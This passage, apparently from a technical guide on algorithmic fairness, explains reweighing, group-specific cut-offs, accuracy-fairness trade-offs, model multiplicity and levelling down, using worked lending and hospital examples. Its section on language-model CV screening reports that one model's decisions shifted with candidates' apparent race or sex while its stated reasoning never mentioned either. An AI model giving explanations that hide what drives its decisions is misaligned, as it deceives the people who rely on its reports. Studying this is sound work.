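| Matching business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Census income | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Dividing the data reduced the violations in three of the four cases but increased errors, probably in part because the learner had only half as many examples. Training results can be misleading. On the COMPAS data, even a model with no constraint came within 0.004 of the limit in training, which left a constraint almost nothing to correct, but the model exceeded the limit by 0.046 on new data. The researchers deliberately chose neural networks that were too complex for the census and COMPAS data, so a simpler model would probably show a smaller difference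 between training and new data.

Splitting the data protects only against chance differences between samples. Cotter and colleagues, like Agarwal's team, assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. If a lender starts advertising in a different city, or a recession changes who defaults, the multipliers from last year's data may no longer keep the gap within its limit, and the lender will find out only by measuring the gap again.

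## What can be changed before or after training instead?

An organisation can change the training records or the rule that turns scores into decisions, and leave the training algorithm as it is. Both approaches work with ordinary training software. Changing the rule also works with a model that the organisation has bought and cannot retrain.

### Changing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe several ways to break the link between group and label in the training records. The least intrusive is reweighing, which leaves every record as it is but makes some count more than others. A person in group g with label y gets the weight

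w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have it. In the example, five men and five women applied for jobs, and employers accepted four of the men and two of the women.

| | Records | Records if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
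| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, three in five of each sex count as accepted.

If a training algorithm cannot use weights, the designer can resample the data instead, duplicating records with a weight above 1 and deleting some with a weight below 1. The designer can choose these records at random or pick those that a preliminary model scores as borderline, on the theory that prejudice affects close calls most. Relabelling is more drastic. In the example, it would change the rejected woman with the best score to accepted and the accepted man with the worst score to rejected. In Kamiran and Calders's tests, relabelling and borderline resampling were especially good at reducing the gap in selection rates with little loss of accuracy.

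All these methods aim at demographic parity, and they treat the difference between the groups' labels as something the model should not learn. That makes sense if the labels record prejudiced decisions, but less sense for the lender whose groups actually default at rates of 50% and 20%. A model that closely fitted the reweighted records would put the average risk at 35% in both groups, so its scores would not be calibrated. Equal averages would not guarantee equal selection rates either.

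A designer can also replace the inputs with a learned representation, a new set of numbers describing each person. Hardt and colleagues explain that the aim is to keep as much of the original information as possible while making the representation independent of group. Feldman's repair does something similar for one input at a time. If a representation contains no information about group, any model that uses only that representation will satisfy demographic parity, whatever it predicts. But, as with adversarial training, it is hard to be sure that the group information is gone. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that one well-known version achieved small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy. However, they judged it by equalized odds, although it was designed for demographic parity.

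### Changing the decision rule

One cut-off per group is enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity, like the 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B that equalised flag rates in the earlier lending example. Equalized odds is harder because the lender has to match two rates, and moving a cut-off changes both. If the score separates good borrowers from bad ones better in group B, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that matches both rates.

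Hardt and his co-authors solve this by making some decisions random. In the original lender example, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The lender can equalize the false positive rates, while keeping the true positive rates equal, by approving a random 4% of group B's flagged applicants and refusing a random 16% of its unflagged ones.

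| Group B | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (200) | 160 | 160 |
| Would repay (800) | 40 | 160 |

Both groups now have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Total errors rise from 280 to 400 among 2,000 applicants. All the extra errors are misclassified good borrowers in group B, and nobody in group A is better off. If both kinds of error count equally, no rule that uses only the flag and the applicant's group can satisfy equalized odds with fewer errors.

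When the lender has a full range of scores, the rule may need two cut-offs for a group. The lender approves everyone below the lower cut-off, refuses everyone above the upper one, and decides at random in between. The lender may not need to randomise if it can accept a small gap. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which a gap of five percentage points is enough, and they provide software that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap.

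Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing four racial groups. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone whose risk of default is below 18%.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to predict every group as inaccurately as the one it predicted worst. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

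The reject-option rule is simpler and changes only decisions near the cut-off. The designer chooses a band of uncertain scores and, within it, approves everyone in the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone in the other group. With a band from 0.40 to 0.60, this is the same as a cut-off of 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The name comes from classifiers that decline to decide uncertain cases. An organisation might send those cases to a person instead.

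The rule starts near the cut-off because changing decisions there adds the fewest errors, as Kamiran and Calders also note about group-specific cut-offs. Approving 100 people with a 51% risk of default, instead of refusing them, adds two errors on average. Approving 100 people with a 60% risk adds 20. But the designer can adjust only the width of the band, so the rule generally cannot match two error rates.

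### The case for leaving training alone

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that concern for equity should affect the decision rule and leave the predictor as accurate as possible. They imagine a planner, such as a government agency hiring its own staff, who has a fixed number of places and values a good outcome more when it goes to someone from a disadvantaged group. Each person admitted adds

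ψ_g × θ(g, w)

to social welfare, where θ(g, w) is the probability of a good outcome for someone in group g with characteristics w, and ψ_g is the weight on that group.

The planner ranks everyone by this product and admits people from the top until the places run out. Suppose the last person admitted has a product of 0.5, and the weights are 1 for the majority and 1.25 for the disadvantaged group. Majority applicants need a 50% chance of doing well, and disadvantaged applicants need 40%. The planner's values change only these cut-offs. The best estimate of θ still uses every informative input, including group membership, and a constraint on training could only make the ranking within each group less accurate.

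The argument also covers biased labels. If prejudiced managers wrote the performance reviews that the model learns to predict, a planner who knows this can adjust the predictions afterwards. Rambachan and his co-authors prove that the planner should ignore the data only if she believes the label carries no information about the true outcome.

This part of the argument depends heavily on what the planner knows about the bias. With the hospital software, a planner could have set a lower cut-off for Black patients to allow for their lower costs. But cost may also be a poor guide to who is sickest within each group, and changing the cut-off would not correct that ranking. The theorem assumes a fixed label, but the hospital researchers improved the result by changing the label. The welfare function is also disputable because it counts only outcomes among the people admitted. Someone who believes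 that applicants have a right to equal error rates, or to a decision that ignores their race, would reject it.

The advice changes when private firms make the decisions and some of them are prejudiced. If the firms can keep their methods secret, Rambachan and colleagues find that the regulator should restrict which inputs they use, and in some cases ban the use of group membership. If the firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator should again allow every input that helps predict the outcome.

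For equalized odds, a theorem from Hardt's team also supports training without a fairness constraint and adjusting the decision rule afterwards, provided the score is nearly ideal. Suppose d is the largest difference, across all groups, labels and cut-offs, between the share of people above the cut-off under the actual score and under the best possible score. If the loss from each error is at most 1, the adjusted rule's average loss is at most 2√2 × d above the lowest that any method could achieve under equalized odds.

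Cruz and Hardt tested whether this holds in practice. They compared 20 methods, consisting of four ordinary training algorithms and various combinations of these with five fairness methods, including the reductions method. They trained each with 50 settings, which gave 1,000 models per test and 11,000 across all 11 tests. The main tests used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as income and employment, with 600,000 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups.

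Cruz and Hardt also corrected two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually adjusted cut-offs until error rates were exactly equal, while allowing other methods a small gap. They had also started from different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model's scores were more accurate. Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model, resetting its cut-offs for accuracy alone. Suppose a constrained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 81% accurate with a gap of 30 points, so neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 80%, the ordinary model probably has the better scores, and should also be more accurate once its cut-offs are set for a gap of 5 points.

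For each task, the researchers took the model that was most accurate before any adjustment, regardless of fairness, and changed its cut-offs to reach each permitted gap. The result matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, allowing for statistical uncertainty. On three of the five main tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so these methods can still be useful. They helped on those tasks by making the scores more accurate.

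This is strong evidence for equalized odds on tabular data, where ordinary algorithms probably come close to the best possible predictions. The study did not cover text or images. Other researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting cut-offs is not optimal, though Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of such cases in their data.

### Comparisons on real policy problems

Survey data omit many of the practical difficulties of running a public programme. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, used three problems they had worked on with governments and a fourth based on public data. In each, an organisation could help or inspect only a limited number of cases.

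| Problem | Cases selected | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | Median income |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to school year |
| Help for school projects that may not reach their funding goal, United States | 1,000 | Poverty level |

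The researchers compared true positive rates because the selected cases would receive help. In models chosen only for accuracy, the rate for one group was 30% to 100% higher than for the other. Removing group membership from the inputs narrowed the gap for the school projects and the pupils, made no difference in housing, and made the jail model slightly less fair. The researchers also tried six resampling schemes. Many helped with the school projects and the pupils, but none produced a fair result for housing or jail.

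Group-specific cut-offs greatly reduced the gap in all four problems, and removed it in most, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The researchers set each group's number of places using one period and tested it on a later one, so the result did not depend on knowing the future. The loss may be small partly because places are scarce. When far more people need help than a programme can reach, an organisation can swap high-risk people from one group for equally high-risk people from another.

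A constraint applied during training reduced the gap only slightly in three problems and widened it in the fourth. Lamba and colleagues warn against blaming the method, which Zafar's team developed. It equalises error rates at the model's own decision boundary, which does not guarantee equal rates at a much stricter cut-off. El Salvador's programme needed a stricter cut-off because it could reach only the 10,000 highest-risk pupils out of about 300,000.

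*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 approaches and several variants on three datasets. Methods applied after training were generally the fastest, were less affected by errors in the training data, and were not sensitive to the choice of model. Changes to the data or to training gave designers more control over the balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's software largely removes that advantage for equalized odds, because it can set cut-offs for any permitted gap between groups' error rates.

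More recent work has not settled the matter. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness methods cannot be ranked in general, because the right measure depends too much on how people will use the model. They add that researchers often test new methods against a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. The 2026 results for OptFair come mainly from tasks with more than two possible outcomes, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

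### When the decision-maker may not use group membership

The strongest objection to group-specific cut-offs is legal. If the cut-off for default risk is 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, a lender would approve an applicant from group A with a 50% risk and refuse one from group B with the same risk. If the groups are races, this practice is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. Kamiran and Calders show that such rules balance accuracy and fairness better than changing decisions at random, but set them aside because the rules use the protected attribute at the time of decision. Their own data methods use it only in training.

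This objection also limits the planner argument and Cruz and Hardt's result, since both allow the decision-maker to act on group membership. A lender that isn't allowed to do this has to use one cut-off for everyone, so it can only adjust the data, the inputs or the training. It could also search among equally accurate models for one with a smaller gap.

However, as the previous section showed, a constrained model that is not given applicants' group uses proxies to determine who gets the more lenient cut-off. This does less precisely what separate cut-offs do openly. A defender of the legal distinction could reply that every applicant at least faces the same formula, and that the lender refuses nobody because of their recorded race.

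The objection is weaker when the groups are not legally protected. In two of the four policy problems, the groups were places that differed by income or poverty, and separate cut-offs for those groups are less likely to break discrimination law.

### When the predictor is a ready-made language model

An employer that uses a ready-made language model to screen CVs usually cannot retrain it. The model may also answer only "yes" or "no", which leaves no score to adjust. The easiest measure is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested such instructions on CVs that were identical except for signs of race or sex.

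The gap in interview rates, averaged over four versions of the instruction, was close to zero when the prompt contained little else. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

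The effect was difficult to predict. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the description's references to diversity made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10% rule. An instruction that works in a simple test may therefore fail once an employer changes the rest of the prompt.

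Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They ran short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that represents race or sex. The edit changes an activation v to

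v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. If texts about Black people average 3 along the race direction and texts about white people average 1, the edit sets every text to 2. The researchers applied it for both race and sex, at every layer of the model and every piece of text.

They tested this on four models whose internal numbers users can access. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real CVs. The edit also worked in the college experiment described earlier. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. Setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint had left the Gemma-3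 models unable to give valid answers.

The evidence covers only two races, two sexes and models from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. The experiment tested whether a model treats matching CVs alike. A model could pass and still select real applicants from different groups at unequal rates, for instance if one group had less access to the experience employers look for.

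Most employers that rent a commercial model cannot edit its activations, but they can test it with CVs that differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex, using the exact prompt they plan to use. Reading the model's explanations is no substitute for this test. Researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

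## How much accuracy does a fairness constraint cost?

A model with a fairness constraint decides some cases differently from one built only for accuracy. If the unconstrained model already makes the best possible predictions and its labels are right, these changes can only add errors. In practice, models are rarely that good and labels are often wrong, so the measured loss of accuracy ranges from large to undetectable, and the fairer model is sometimes more accurate.

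### Why the most accurate rule has a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the central result for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. The same argument works for a lender. Let p(X) be the probability that an applicant with inputs X would repay, and let c be the probability at which a loan breaks even. If d(X) is 1 when the lender approves and 0 when it refuses, its average gain is proportional to

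E[d(X) × (p(X) − c)]

Each approved applicant adds p − c to the total. Approving someone whose p is below c lowers the total, and refusing someone whose p is above c gives up a gain. The best rule is therefore to approve everyone whose p is above c and nobody else, whatever their group. When both kinds of error count equally, c is 0.5 and this rule is also the most accurate. A fairness constraint only removes rules from the lender's options, so it cannot make a better one available.

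Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, generally has a different cut-off for each group. The groups share a cut-off only if their probabilities happen to be distributed so that it gives them the equal rates the constraint requires. Even if two groups have the same average risk, a single cut-off will usually select them at different rates when one group has more people at the extremes.

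In this example, each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender knows their chances of repaying as precisely as its inputs allow.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 500 |

With one cut-off at 0.5, the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. It can expect 780 correct decisions in group A and 760 in group B, or 77% overall. The next table shows three ways to reach equal approval rates.

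| Approval rate in both groups | Decisions that change | Expected to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Approve 200 more in B with a 0.2 chance | 71% |
| 60% | Approve 100 more in B with a 0.2 chance, refuse 100 in A with a 0.6 chance | 73% |
| 50% | Refuse 200 in A with a 0.6 chance | 75% |

Approving a person with a 20% chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, cuts the probability of a correct decision from 80% to 20%. Refusing a person with a 60% chance cuts it only from 60% to 40%. Approving fewer people in group A therefore achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. This is levelling down, because it refuses 200 more people in group A, 120 of whom would have repaid, and benefits nobody in group B.

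The best way to meet the constraint depends on how bad the lender considers each mistake. A public lender might regard a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a default. Its break-even point would be 0.25, so it would still start by approving the same people. But refusing the 200 people in group A would now be seven times as bad as approving 200 more in group B, so it would choose the 70% rate. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which restates the single cut-off result, notes that in lending and hiring the decision-maker often never observes what a rejected applicant would have done. A lender that counts only the losses it observes will leave out the people it refused who would have repaid.

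Small adjustments to the cut-off add far fewer errors than large ones, because changing decisions near the original cut-off adds the fewest errors. Suppose 1,000 applicants have chances of repaying spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.51 changes ten decisions and adds about 0.1 expected errors. Raising it to 0.60, an adjustment ten times as large, changes 100 decisions and adds about ten expected errors, a hundred times as many.

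### Costs measured on real data

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of three fairness constraints using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race as an input. They set race-specific cut-offs that met each constraint while detaining 30% of defendants. In the table, "low risk" defendants are those who would have been released under a single cut-off for all races.

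| Constraint | Low-risk share of those detained | Increase in violent crime by those released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off also had drawbacks. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

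In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that group-specific cut-offs barely reduced accuracy in the four policy problems described earlier. They measured accuracy as precision among the selected cases.

Equalising true positive rates changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, although the original difference in the school support programme had reached 250%. When the researchers adjusted every candidate model for the mental health programme, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. It also stayed about the same when they varied the number of people the programme could reach.

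None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had only a few time periods to compare, but the changes were also too small to matter much to the agencies. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the loss of precision was small because places were scarce. They expect larger losses where a programme reaches further down the list, or where the inputs are much less predictive for one group. The Broward County rule, which detained nearly a third of defendants, may be an example.

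The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that on one dataset, adjusting the decisions of three models removed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates for each. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one model and 14.8 for another, but by only 1.0 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On COMPAS and a set of census data, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. These figures include the effect of changing the decision objective, so they probably do not measure the effect of the fairness constraint alone.

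### The frontier between accuracy and fairness

An algorithm's inputs determine how good a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is available. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe each possible algorithm by its error rates for two groups. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error rate nor the gap between them is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the pairs of error rates that no available algorithm dominates.

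People can disagree about the best point on the frontier. A utilitarian would minimise the average error, a follower of John Rawls would minimise the error of the worse-off group, and a strict egalitarian would minimise the gap between the groups' errors. But none of them has a reason to choose an algorithm that another algorithm dominates.

The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are "group-balanced" or "group-skewed". Inputs are balanced if the best algorithm for each group gives that group a lower error rate than the other group. Moving along the frontier then lowers one group's error rate and raises the other's, and fairness can never justify a change that raises both. Inputs are skewed if one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other. This can happen, for example, when hospitals keep more accurate records for rich patients than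 for poor ones.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which a yes-or-no score is right for 75% of one group and 67% of the other. Following the score gives both groups their lowest possible error rates, 25% and 33%. If the algorithm cannot use group membership, it can narrow the gap only by following the score less often. Replacing the score with a coin toss for half the people raises the error rates to 37.5% and 41.7%. Closing the gap completely means ignoring the score, which raises both error rates to 50%.

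An algorithm that can use group membership could toss a coin for a third of the better-predicted group and follow the score for everyone else. Both groups would then have an error rate of 33%. Equalizing the error rates this way loses much less accuracy, but it still doesn't help the worse-predicted group, which would need better inputs. Liang and colleagues point out that new inputs that balance a skewed set would also remove the need to consider making both groups worse off.

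### Equally accurate models can differ in fairness

Many real models fall short of the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so a designer may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), Black, Raghavan and Barocas use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of equally accurate models that differ internally. Such models can also make different decisions.

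Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants, half of whom would repay. One model wrongly approves 100 people in group A and wrongly refuses 100 in group B. A second model wrongly approves 50 people and wrongly refuses 50 in each group. Both models are 80% accurate, but the first approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, while the second approves 50% of each.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by retraining models thousands of times on random parts of the same data. They used income, employment and mortgage records and three common types of model. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the fairest and least fair versions, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. In most cases, choosing the version with the smallest gap would have lowered accuracy only slightly.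 The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it might have lowered accuracy by about 5%.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that even when a large number of models are equally accurate, their predictions may still agree for most people, which leaves less room to improve fairness by choosing among the models.

### How a search for a less discriminatory alternative works

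A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. In a US disparate impact case, a plaintiff can use one to show that the disparity was avoidable. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that US agencies have disagreed on whether the alternative must perform equally well or only comparably well.

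The simplest search is to train many versions of a model, discard those that are not accurate enough, and pick the one with the smallest gap on data not used in training. Some lenders train thousands of versions and accept a 1% to 2% loss in performance, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested such a search on the 1994 census data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, using random samples of the training data or different random starting values. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and measured its performance on new data. The table compares the chosen version with the average one. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

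| Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |
| Random forest, new starting values | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

All the reductions in the gap were statistically significant, and the changes in utility were too, except for the decision tree's. On the much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

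Even a careful search often misses the fairest candidate. The chosen version also had the smallest gap on new data in 30% to 73% of trials on the census data, depending on the model, and in less than 2% of trials on the German data. A company acting in good faith may therefore reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it chose, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing companies for this.

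The opposite problem arises in court, where a plaintiff can design an alternative after seeing the data. A rule could approve exactly the past applicants who repaid, then approve everyone in a later set. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative. A court must also judge whether one could reasonably expect the model to work on new people.

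A company might reply that no fairer model can exist at its level of accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this would be true. Here the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad borrowers whom it approves, and utility is TPR − λ × FPR. A rule with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists if the model's utility is no higher than

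U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where r₁ is higher than r₂.

In the earlier approval example, 600 people in group A and 460 in group B would repay. With λ equal to 1, U* is about 0.87 and the lender's single cut-off has a utility of 0.53, so by this test a fairer rule exists. But the formula covers every possible set of decisions, including those that require knowing in advance who will repay. The lender already uses all the information in its inputs, and equal approval still lowers its accuracy from 77% to 75%. The theorem shows that a fairer rule is mathematically possible, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that anyone can build one.

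They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. The difficulty is a weak excuse for not searching, because a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule very close to the best.

### When to stop searching, and how to check the result

Hays and colleagues suggest that a company should stop training new models when the expected benefit of another one falls below its cost. If a new model costs $10 and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, it should stop when the expected reduction from another model falls below 0.01 points.

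Each additional model brings less benefit as the search continues. After 60 models trained in the same way, the average chance that the next will be the best so far is 1 in 61. If the smallest gap found is 5 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 5 points, so the expected reduction is no more than about 0.08 points. Hays and colleagues use a more cautious version of this calculation, which the company could show to a court. In their experiments, the benefit fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. But they trained on samples of only 3,000 records, and lenders with far more data would probably see less variation between models.

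A smaller gap on one test set may also be due to chance. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose training an alternative algorithm on part of the data and using the rest to test whether the improvement is statistically significant. They repeat this with several random splits and take the median result, because an analyst free to report any single split might keep trying until one gave the desired answer. With ten independent attempts at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

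Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital software described earlier, using records of 48,784 patients and keeping the limit of 3% of patients selected for extra care. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the selected patients in each racial group had in the following year, and unfairness by the difference between the groups. They found that a simple linear model could greatly reduce the difference without selecting healthier patients from either group. The software probably had unusual room for improvement because it predicted cost and they judged it by illness.

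### When biased labels hide a gain in accuracy

If the labels are biased, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy measured on those labels while increasing accuracy on the true labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint produces the model most accurate on the true labels.

For example, two groups each have 1,000 job applicants, half of whom look strong on paper. In both groups, 90% of the strong-looking applicants and 10% of the others are qualified. The most accurate rule is to accept everyone who looks strong. But past managers wrongly recorded a random 60% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. In the records, only 36% of strong-looking applicants in group B are qualified, so an unconstrained model that can use group membership will reject the whole group.

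| | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-looking applicants in group A | Accept | Accept |
| Strong-looking applicants in group B | Reject | Accept |
| Accuracy against the records | 85% | 78% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 90% |

The constraint works because the managers' errors were random. Among the people in group B still recorded as qualified, 90% look strong, the same share as in group A. Accepting everyone who looks strong therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records.

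The bias must not be too severe. If the managers had misrecorded 90% of the qualified people in group B, the constrained model with the highest accuracy on the records would reject everyone in both groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many more kinds of data and models, but still requires the truly best model to satisfy the constraint. When nobody knows how the labels went wrong, a constraint may not correct for the errors.

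### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off. One argument is that many fairness criteria, such as equalized odds, already include accuracy, so meeting them cannot reduce it. This is mistaken, because a model can equalise error rates by making more errors in the group it predicts better, as in Liang and colleagues' example.

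Cofone also relies on model multiplicity, which is a good reason to doubt that a company's current model is the fairest at its level of accuracy. This argument no longer applies once the model can't be made fairer without losing accuracy.

The strongest argument concerns biased labels, such as arrests used as a measure of crime. Cofone cites a review of many studies, which found that police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. The Broward County estimates of extra violent crime also depend on arrests, so they may overstate how much the constraints would reduce actual safety. But even if a label is biased, a particular constraint may not correct the bias by the right amount. The argument is also weaker for labels closer to what the decision-maker cares about, such as missed loan payments.

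The trade-off is unavoidable only if the model makes the best possible use of its inputs, the inputs are fixed, the labels are correct, and the most accurate rule violates the chosen criterion. People who call it unavoidable sometimes don't state all of these assumptions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also consider only immediate effects, leaving out any long-term effects of detaining more people from one group.

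They also show why a single cut-off is not always fair. Suppose 20% of both Black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. Its model gives Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but it ignores information that would distinguish between white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Using the ignored information would make the predictions more accurate and the treatment more equal.

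Designers can often change what the theorem holds fixed. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites work in which researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. A lender that blames a disparity on the need for accuracy should be able to show that it tried these methods and looked for a fairer model that was equally accurate.

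## When does a fairness constraint fail the people it is meant to protect?

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint without helping anyone in the worse-off group, and sometimes while harming them.

### Levelling down

In the earlier lending example, the most accurate way to equalise approval rates was to level down, refusing 200 more people in group A without helping anyone in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that standard methods tend to produce this result because most fairness criteria require only that two rates match. Demographic parity, for example, holds whenever a model selects the same share of each group, whether that is everyone, nobody or anything in between. Designers usually choose the share that maximises accuracy.

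The main example is an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients, 150 in each group will develop cancer, and the hospital's records are less informative about Black patients.

| Predicted risk | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
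| 60% | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 150 | 300 |
| 0% | 700 | 600 |

If the model flags everyone with a risk above 50%, it finds 120 of the 150 cancers in white patients and 90 of the 150 in Black patients. The hospital could close this gap by also flagging 150 of the Black patients with a 20% risk. That would find 30 more cancers but cause 120 more false alarms, adding 90 errors overall. Or the hospital could stop flagging the 50 white patients with a 60% risk, which would miss 30 more cancers but avoid 20 false alarms, adding only ten errors.

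| | True positive rate, white | True positive rate, Black | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 60% | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Equal rates, fewest errors | 60% | 60% | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| At least 80% in each group | 80% | 80% | 60 | 160 | 220 |

A training algorithm that weights all errors equally will select the second row. It would select the third if the hospital weighted a missed cancer three times as heavily as a false alarm. Someone reading a report that gives only the gap between the groups could not distinguish these two rows, because the gap is zero in both.

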